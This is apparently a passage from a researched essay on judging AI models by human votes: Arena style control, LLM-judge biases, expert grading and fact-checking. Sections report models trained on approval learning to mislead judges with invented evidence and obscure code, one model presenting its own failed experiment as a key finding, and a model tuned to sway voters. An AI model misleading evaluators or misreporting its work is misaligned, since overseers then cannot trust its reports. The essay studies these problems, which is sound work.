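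Because any test of this design uses accuracy as its standard of success, it can show that paired choices agree with a benchmark but not that they capture anything the benchmark misses. To show that, researchers have to look at answers that an answer key would mark as equal.

### Choosing between two good pieces of writing

Ying and colleagues built a set of such answers, WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025. It contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poems and film scripts to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. A filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, so that the remaining differences would mostly be in quality.

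Eleven annotators experienced in judging creative work took eight hours of training and scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original and good enough to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. They then tested whether automated judges would choose the same text as the annotators, which guessing would do half the time.

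Four reward models of the usual kind, which return a single number for each text, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. That average is approximate because two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Fourteen language models acting as judges, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 53.9%. Among reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones, but two others agreed on only 50% to 63%.

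Ying and colleagues conclude that current preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors, not to recognise good writing, but the averages make the case look stronger than it is. A judge guessing at random on 1,200 pairs would rarely score more than 3 points from 50%, and some judges did much better than that. In English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 65.7%, while o3 agreed on 48.1%. All of these judges are models from 2025 or earlier.

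Some of the differences between genres are probably noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 20 of 25 pairs of English poems (80%) but 8 of 23 pairs of English scripts (35%). But 13 of the 14 language models agreed with the annotators on fewer than half of the script pairs. Since they all judged the same few pairs, they may favor a kind of dialogue that the annotators do not.

Ying and colleagues found that trained readers could agree on which of two acceptable texts was better, and that most automated judges could not predict their choice. This supports the case that preference adds something, since an answer key could not have ranked these pairs. However, the researchers kept only pairs on which annotators agreed, so the dataset cannot show how often people agree about writing in general. The annotators also followed a written scale that rewarded originality, whereas an ordinary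 user who needs a quick thank-you note might prefer a predictable one.

### Can a model stand in for the voter?

Developers still have reason to collect votes because language models don't always predict people's choices. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, that model would choose it in 68 when acting as the judge.

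A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference is not always a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that better answers explain much of the preference, but that some of it persists when the judge's own answer is wrong. Arena's comparison with people partly allows for differences in quality, since people should also choose better answers more often. But the comparison cannot show whether the people or the model judged better in any particular case.

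The effect of self-preference on a whole ranking may be smaller. When Remeli and Hardt adjusted for their judges' preference for models from the same family, the order of the models barely changed. Their judges could consider whether an answer was correct. A judge has less to check in a condolence letter, so self-preference could matter more there.

There is also some direct evidence that votes contain information AI judges lack. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its votes and says the model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. Arena sells evaluations based on its votes, so it has an interest in this result. A model that predicts votes better has also learned what voters like, which may reflect their weaknesses as well as their good judgement.

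### Ten minutes with a speech assistant

Spoken conversation is a natural place to look for qualities that benchmarks miss, because a correct reply can still be tiresome to listen to. In *Putting HUMANS First*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) compared the benchmark scores of seven speech assistants with users' opinions of them. Each of 776 native English speakers in the United States spoke to one assistant for ten minutes and then rated the conversation on a six-point scale. Most had a task to complete, such as booking a flight, and a fifth could talk about anything.

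| Assistant | Overall satisfaction (out of 6) | Average benchmark score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini, with separate speech software | 4.51 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 0.384 |

The benchmark score is an average over 40 tasks, such as recognising speech and following instructions. Its correlation with satisfaction was strong, at 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. A buyer who knew only the benchmark scores would have avoided the worst assistant. But two assistants with the same benchmark score, GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni, differed widely in satisfaction. Users rated them 0.77 points apart, more than four times the standard error of that difference.

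Seven assistants are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be weak or almost perfect. The difference between GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni is better evidence, since more than 100 people rated each.

The users' comments suggest what the benchmarks left out. The most common complaints were about robotic speech (43%), stilted conversation (19%) and long-windedness (17%), while only 9% were about poor speech recognition. Across individual ratings, however, overall satisfaction correlated more strongly with the quality of the replies (0.77) and success at the task (0.78) than with naturalness (0.63), so the complaints don't show that people cared more about manner than results. People may complain about a robotic voice because it is easy to notice and describe, and still be satisfied if the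 assistant books the flight.

Gan and colleagues then gave some benchmark questions more weight than others, fitting the weights to the satisfaction ratings. A selection of 100 questions weighted this way predicted satisfaction with a correlation of 0.98. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because each calculation included six assistants whose ratings had helped to set the weights. If the method held up on new assistants, it would weaken the case for preference somewhat, because it would mean that benchmarks already contain most of the relevant information, which a plain average loses. But researchers would still need people's ratings to find the right weights.

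People rated one assistant at a time instead of choosing between two. They judged a whole conversation after trying to get something done, which is closer to ordinary use than glancing at two replies. Each person heard only one assistant, so a generous rater could raise its average, but random assignment and about 110 raters per assistant should keep that effect small.

### Office work graded by hand

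The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap between benchmarks and performance in professional work. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was happy to hand the task over to the model.

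In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two scored about the same on the index, but when people graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, much as the LLM judges in Arena's study did.

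The index was also an imperfect guide in October, when GPT-6 Astra ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on it but Hong and colleagues gave both an average of 65% for their work. Their examples show problems that a benchmark score can miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the tested models to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, while a human designer made a simple one.

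A small set of tasks can exaggerate a difference between two models. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on an average over 11 tasks would be about 15 points, which a 17-point lead would only just exceed. The tasks also come from one organisation with its own house style. The result is a good reason to doubt that a tie on an index means equal usefulness, but a weaker reason to think that Claude Fable 5.2 would be 17 points better at another organisation.

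Epoch's graders knew the work and used written criteria to judge each result against a fixed standard. An Arena voter, by contrast, compares two answers with each other and can prefer one even if both are unusable. She might also have liked GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, because its false finding was the most interesting part of the write-up and she could only have discovered the mistake by examining the settings.

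Arena's rankings don't show that its voters noticed the qualities Epoch's graders rewarded. At the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 was only about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the general text leaderboard. Most of those votes were about everyday conversation, where the two models may be about equally good. A company choosing a model for research work would learn more from a few days of expert grading than from thousands of such votes.

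## Length, formatting and tone

A voter who doesn't check an experiment's settings can still see that one write-up is longer, has clear headings and sounds confident. If voters favour these features regardless of content, a leaderboard partly ranks models by how they present their answers.

### Where style ends and content begins

*Style* here means the features of an answer that can change while its content stays the same. For example, the letter to the landlord could ask for a repair by Friday in a paragraph or a list, warmly or curtly.

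The definition is simple but hard to apply. A longer answer may contain more information or just more repetition. Numbering the steps of a recipe adds no information, but it helps a cook find her place. Even tone can carry content, since "the boiler may need replacing" and "the boiler needs replacing" are different claims.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether five language models, acting as judges, prefer longer answers for their length or their completeness. The study padded some answers without improving them and cut others short so that they left something out. A preference for length itself would favour the padded answers, whereas a preference for completeness would only favour full answers over truncated ones. On a scale where zero means indifference to padding, three of the five judges scored between 0.24 and 0.44 in favour of it, but they also chose the complete answer over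 the truncated one at least 88% of the time. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the unpadded version, and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

A judge can favour a longer answer for its padding or its completeness, and counting how often longer answers win doesn't separate the two. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Those extra words could have been filler or another important fact.

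### How style control works

*Style control* is a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. The LMSYS research group introduced it in *Does style matter?* (2024) for Chatbot Arena, which the group ran at the time. The adjustment adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

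For each battle, the software first measures how much the two answers differ on each feature. For length, it calculates:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes a gap count for more when both answers are short. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. The software then rescales each feature so that one unit is a standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference. If z₁ to z₄ are the four rescaled differences, the formula for a win becomes:

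P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each γ (gamma) is the weight of one feature and is the same for every model. The software estimates the weights and the models' strengths together, again by maximum likelihood. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to do better in the battles where they write more, the fit gives length a positive weight.

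Suppose that model A usually writes more than model B and wins 60% of their battles. The odds are 60 to 40, and the natural logarithm of 60/40 is 0.405. This number, the *log-odds*, is the sum inside the brackets of the formula. Suppose also that the fit attributes 0.3 of it to A's greater length. That leaves 0.105 for the difference in strength, and the adjusted win rate is:

1 / (1 + e^−0.105) ≈ 0.526, or 52.6%

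A's lead on the Elo-like scale shrinks from about 70 points to about 18. If length had accounted for 0.5, the adjusted win rate would have been 47.6% and B would have ranked above A, even though users preferred A's answers.

LMSYS fitted the weights three times, with different features included:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
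| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length weight of 0.249 means that an answer longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of the battles it would otherwise have split evenly. The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the fit includes length, because answers with lists tend to be longer. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant feature and that formatting mattered much less.

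### How the ranks moved in 2024

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested. These are some of the changes on the general leaderboard in August 2024:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
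| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus far more than adjusting for length, which suggests that it had lost more votes through plain layout than through brevity. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to joint first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

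The new order fitted the anecdotes better, but this is weak evidence that it was more accurate, because the anecdotes had prompted the analysis.

### Arena's practice now

*RSI Arena* (2026), which applied style control to its own votes, reports that Arena's leaderboard has used the method by default since May 2025. A lead on a style-controlled leaderboard predicts how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, but it does not directly predict how often users prefer the answers they actually get.

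Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style and returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two influences unrelated to style, adding a feature to the fit for each. It had started turning some one-model chats into battles, in which the answer on the left had an advantage, as did any model from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

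The weights also vary between groups of voters, although small samples make the differences hard to measure. *RSI Arena* estimated a length weight of 0.169 in its first stage and 0.394 in its second. The 95% intervals were −0.036 to 0.370 and 0.242 to 0.559, and both include the 0.249 that Arena published in 2024.

### Votes on a French arena

A much larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, a blind arena that the French government runs. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of its votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. It measured Arena's four features as well as emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary (the share of different words in each stretch of 50).

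When all the features were fitted together, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. The increase was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. In an even match, each of these would raise the win rate from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Lists made no clear difference after accounting for the other features.

Effects this small matter because a model tends to format its answers the same way in every battle. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. The scores changed less than the rankings, with a correlation of 0.93 between adjusted and unadjusted scores.

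Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether the adjustment brought the ranking closer to outside benchmarks, and found no good evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side. This is sensible because readers can then see which models' rankings depend on presentation without having to treat presentation as a fault.

### What the adjustment cannot settle

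Style control relies on votes that people cast for other reasons, and in those votes style and content vary together. The code that renewed the access key made one of the programmer's scripts longer than the other. If she had chosen that script because it renewed the key, style control would still have attributed part of the win to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of a question that needs reasoning, where an answer that explains each step is both longer and better.

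One way to reduce the problem is to compare only models of similar strength. Liu (2026) did this with about 98,000 battles that Arena released. He predicted the winners from 11 features, including word count and formatting, without using the meaning of the text. Given a random win and a random loss, his predictions ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions based on those win rates.

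Liu's result shows that style helps to predict votes even when models are evenly matched. His conclusion that formatting decides the winner in these contests is too strong, because 58.5% is not far above chance. Also, two models that are equally good on average can still write one good and one poor answer to the same prompt, and the good answer may be better organised too. The result therefore doesn't show that voters would have chosen differently if only the style had changed.

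The adjustment can also remove too little. Suppose one assistant tells the tenant "your landlord must fix this within 24 hours", and another tells her that the deadline depends on where she lives. If the two answers have the same length and formatting, all four differences are zero. She may vote for the first answer because it sounds confident, and style control will count her vote as evidence that the first assistant is stronger.

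Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena noticed that newer models sounded more emotionally expressive, and in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they added emoji and sentiment to the features they adjust for. But a cheerful tone may go with better answers, as Arena acknowledges, so adjusting for it has the same weakness as adjusting for length. The list of features also can't include everything that makes an answer's style persuasive.

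Using one weight for all prompts can also hide opposite effects. If headers make a set of instructions easier to follow but spoil a condolence letter, the two effects could cancel out, giving headers a weight of zero and leaving both kinds of vote unadjusted. Separate weights for each kind of task would help, but each would be estimated from fewer votes.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

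An experiment can avoid much of this confusion by showing people two versions of the same answer that differ only in style. In 2024, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

Bharadwaj and colleagues started with prompts such as "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" and had GPT-4o write an answer to each. GPT-4o then rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, for instance by making it longer and changing nothing else, and rewrote that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, rather than using the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each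 of 100 pairs and took the majority. They recruited paid participants online for four of the features and judged vagueness themselves, because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

Four reward models and three LLM judges also compared the pairs. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did.

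The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the version that agreed more with the user about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but the LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

The result for length seems to conflict with Arena's data, where longer answers tend to win. One explanation is that longer answers on Arena usually say more, whereas the extra words in this study were supposed to add nothing. Another is that the participants noticed padding that a hurried visitor to Arena would miss, because they had to justify each choice in writing and could lose their payment for careless work. If so, their choices are closer to considered preferences than Arena's votes.

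However, the experiment did not isolate length perfectly. In the published example, the short answer says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, but it also replaces plain words with phrases like "muscular fortification", so a reader could reject it for its stiff prose rather than its length. The judges also often disagreed. A majority chose one version in 89 of the 100 length pairs, but the published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed in only 14 of those. The margin of error on the 33.7% is about 10 percentage points, so the preference for shorter answers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

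Votes on ordinary answers may not show how readers feel about jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, where little else differed, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany expertise that people value, so a statistical adjustment could give jargon a positive weight even though readers dislike it. The two groups also judged different prompts, which could explain part of the gap.

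Reward models can also learn to overvalue features such as length and jargon, and pass this on to the assistants they train. To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. In a version trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, the preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. Scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed. But when they trained the models against structure, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That increase is within the margin of error, but it is what we would expect if the training removed a preference that people share.

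Other comparisons also suggest automated judges favour longer answers more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o chose differently from people in 419 test cases. In 248 of these (59%), people had preferred the concise answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked readers to compare passages by scientists with versions that a language model had reworded to improve them. Readers favoured the reworded versions most strongly for clarity and excitement. But they preferred the original for a substantial share of the texts and had no clear preference for many others, and some readers consistently leaned towards the originals. The five participants interviewed afterwards were generally negative about writing by language models. Rewording can change emphasis and meaning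 as well as style, so this is a less controlled test than adding a list, but it suggests that no single style suits every reader.

### Bias or part of a good answer?

The main argument for removing the effect of style is that style is easy to change. A developer can make a model write longer answers without making it know more, and if its score rises as a result, the score is misleading about the model's abilities. Users can also change the style themselves by asking for a shorter answer or no headings, but they can't supply a model's missing knowledge by asking for it. *Style Outweighs Substance* adds that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. The risk is a practical one. In April 2025, Arena complained that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

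But people have to read the answers, and a clear layout saves them time. Most users will also take whatever format an assistant gives them by default. The near-90% preference for structured answers is hard to dismiss as a mistake, because people chose with both versions in front of them. Length can also be a sign of substance. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for style made little difference to the ranking when answers had a known correct result.

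There is a strong case for treating padding and needless jargon as biases, since people tend to reject them when the content is otherwise similar, but only a weak case for treating structure as one. How to treat length in general depends on what the extra words add, which a token count cannot measure.

The choice of ranking should therefore depend on how the assistant will be used. A company that builds an assistant into its own product and sets the length and layout of every reply has good reason to prefer the adjusted ranking. Someone who uses the assistant as it comes should also look at the unadjusted ranking, because they will read the answers at their actual length.

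## Errors that the person judging cannot see

A voter cannot always tell whether an answer is true, even though she can see its length and layout. Suppose the tenant's landlord reads only Portuguese, so she asks for a translation of her letter and gets two. She wrote that the boiler is broken, but one translation has "old" instead of "broken". If she reads Portuguese, she will notice and vote for the other. If she has a dictionary and half an hour, she could find the mistake, but she may not bother. If she knows no Portuguese and has no way to check, she can only compare how the two translations look. The last case is common because people often ask for help with things they can't do themselves.

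### What it takes to reward accuracy

Voters can reward accuracy only as far as they detect errors, which takes knowledge, time and a motive to check. Suppose one answer is accurate and the other contains an error. A share d of voters detect the error and choose the accurate answer. The rest judge on other grounds, and a share q of them happen to choose the accurate answer anyway. Its chance of winning a vote is then:

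P(accurate answer wins) = d + (1 − d)q

If the false answer sounds more confident, q may be below one half. These are some invented figures with q at 40%:

| Voters | Share who detect the error | Accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Most know the answer | 90% | 94% |
| Most could check, but few do | 30% | 58% |
| Hardly any could check | 5% | 43% |

If 40% of the voters who miss the error still prefer the accurate answer (q = 40%), that answer wins a majority only if more than one voter in six detects the error. If q is above one half, the accurate answer wins even when nobody detects the error, because it also looks better to most voters. The result therefore depends on how often people detect errors and which answer they prefer when they don't.

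### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) look for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models of that time. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that, of the ten kinds of error, refusing to answer lowered the rating most and factual errors lowered it much less.

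The second group either didn't notice the factual errors or noticed them and didn't much mind. Factual errors were harder to spot than refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either assertive or unsure, and checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. The crowdworkers found too few errors overall, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also reported more errors in the unsure answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The unsure answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

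The researchers used their own checking as the standard in this experiment, and they accept that it is not strictly unbiased. The experiment is still good evidence that q can fall below one half, since people who can't detect an error may take confidence as a sign of truth.

### Training a model on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to detect. They trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers and had people judge the models' work before and after training.

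In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Judges in both tasks earned more when they were right.

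The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The judges' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

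| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first case, a reading task, people judging the trained model's answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The judges had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

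The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, so the judges had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but programs like it often failed the judge's first test.

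Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than this kind of training in general.

The judges had a time limit, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Even before the training, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. The study is therefore about people who could check an answer but don't have time to do it properly. Wen and colleagues think this describes much crowdsourced feedback, which people often give after only a minute or so. The models were very small by today's standards, so the size of the effect may be different now.

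### Citations that few people open

An assistant with web search can cite its sources, so readers should be able to check its claims easily by opening a link. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes that ordinary users cast on such assistants in spring 2025, using the same kind of fit that LMSYS used for style control. Answers with more citations tended to win.

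For about 800 of the conversations, a language model then compared each claim with the page the assistant had cited for it. The weight in the fit was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant citations. If the scaling is the same as in style control, either weight would turn an even match into a win rate of about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim made no clear difference.

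Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of both kinds, so users may have been rewarding breadth. An experiment that changed only the links could settle this. But if users often opened the links, irrelevant citations should have reduced an answer's votes, and there is no sign that they did.

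Other results from the same site are more encouraging. Miroyan and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search, in ordinary chat battles and hid the citations. Over 544 battles the two versions did about equally well, but users preferred the version with search for factual questions. They may have recognised better information, or they may have liked the more precise dates and figures, which would be just as appealing if they were false.

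*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) broke answers from about 7,000 Search Arena battles into individual facts and scored how well each answer covered the important ones it should contain. These scores correlated significantly with the votes. This does not conflict with the finding about citations, because an answer can include every important fact and still include a false one. Voters may be better at noticing missing facts than false ones.

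### Arena's factuality leaderboard

Arena now accepts that votes do not measure accuracy well enough. On 14 July 2026 it launched a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The ranking covers the Text and Search leaderboards and was off by default at launch.

*Factuality in the Arena* describes how Arena checks answers. The company takes a random sample of battles, and its software splits each answer into claims. The software keeps only those it could check on the web, such as the president's age, and drops opinions, such as whether the president is doing a good job. Language models with web search then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims whose truth it has already established.

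The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and the size of the gap determines how clear the win is:

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−(pA − pB)/T))

Here pA and pB are the two averages, and F is 0.5 for a tie and close to 1 for a clear win by A. Arena chose the constant T so that F varies as much as human votes do. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when the claims are true overall and loses when they are false. If neither does, Arena uses only the vote.

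Arena then looks for a single set of scores that fits both kinds of result as well as possible. Apart from a small technical term, it minimises:

(1 − w) × (misfit with votes) + w × (misfit with factual results)

When w, the weight on accuracy, is zero, models are ranked by votes as usual, and when it is 100%, only accuracy counts. The default is 25%, which according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) is enough to keep an inaccurate model from scoring high while still respecting people's preferences. Choosing the weight is a judgement about how much accuracy matters, so more data could not show that 25% is right.

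By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 Text battles and 40,000 Search battles. It rated 87% of the Text claims and 89% of the Search claims as true. Voters still see false claims often, because each answer usually contains several claims. The average Text answer contains five checkable claims, so there are about two false claims for every three answers. The average Search answer contains nearly ten, of which about one is false.

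Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, so a buyer who wants an accurate assistant learns little from the ranking by votes. The correlation compares whole models and does not show how often people chose the less factual answer in a battle.

The scores moved in different directions as Arena gave factuality more weight:

| Models (July 2026) | Change in score |
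|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT, SpaceXAI's Grok | Up or flat |
| Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini | Down or flat |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 | Down heavily |
| Most open-source models | Down |

Most of the models that people liked best lost points. Part of that drop would be expected when two measures are only weakly related, because the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other. The drop does not show that voters actively prefer false answers.

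The trend over time is more worrying, because preference scores rose at nearly every company while only OpenAI's flagship models became steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 ones, and no Claude Opus model was more factual than Opus 4.5, from November 2025, until Opus 4.8. If votes closely followed accuracy, the two scores should have risen together.

### What the automated checker can get wrong

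Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, which is plausible for claims that anyone can look up. But checkers can also be wrong. Arena gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of false information, although that has been the tower's official height since a new antenna was added in 2022. An automated checker relying on an old web page would make the same mistake.

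Checkers also disagree with each other. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, five leading models disagreed when they rated the same 1,000 claims on a five-point scale from true to false, even though such models have similar accuracy on public benchmarks. The claims came from users of Lenz, the fact-checking platform that ran the test. People probably submit doubtful claims more often than obvious ones, so the models might agree more about typical answers on Arena. Arena combines several verifiers to reduce this problem, but combining them helps less if they all read the same mistaken page.

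Averaging the scores of an answer's claims would have limits even if the checker were perfect. It treats every claim alike, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. It also favours answers that say little, because an answer with nine true claims and one false one averages about 0.9 and loses to an answer with a single true claim. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" for this reason, and relies on the votes to penalise assistants that avoid saying anything. The checker also doesn't cover false statements about the assistant's own work, such as claiming to have run tests that it never ran.

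About a quarter of Text battles contain no checkable claim. The tenant's letter would probably contain none either, so the vote would be the only evidence about it. If she asked about her rights instead, the checker would be more useful, because legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy of any field Arena examined.

### Surge AI's attack on voting

Arena's harshest critic is Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and evaluations to AI developers and so competes with it. Surge compares Arena's ranking to choosing a doctor by the votes of internet users who have listened for two seconds. It argues that voters skim and have no incentive to be careful, and that no statistical correction can fix data this poor. Surge reviewed 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

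In one example, the user chose an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. A user who hardly remembers the film would have had to look up the scene to catch the mistake. In the other, the user chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Anyone with a calculator could have caught that mistake, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

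Surge describes the 52% as wrong votes, but its reviewers' disagreement with the voters does not show which side is mistaken. Unlike Surge's reviewers, the voter wrote the prompt and knows what she wanted. Careful reviewers also disagree with each other, as the experts in *Chatbot Arena* sometimes did.

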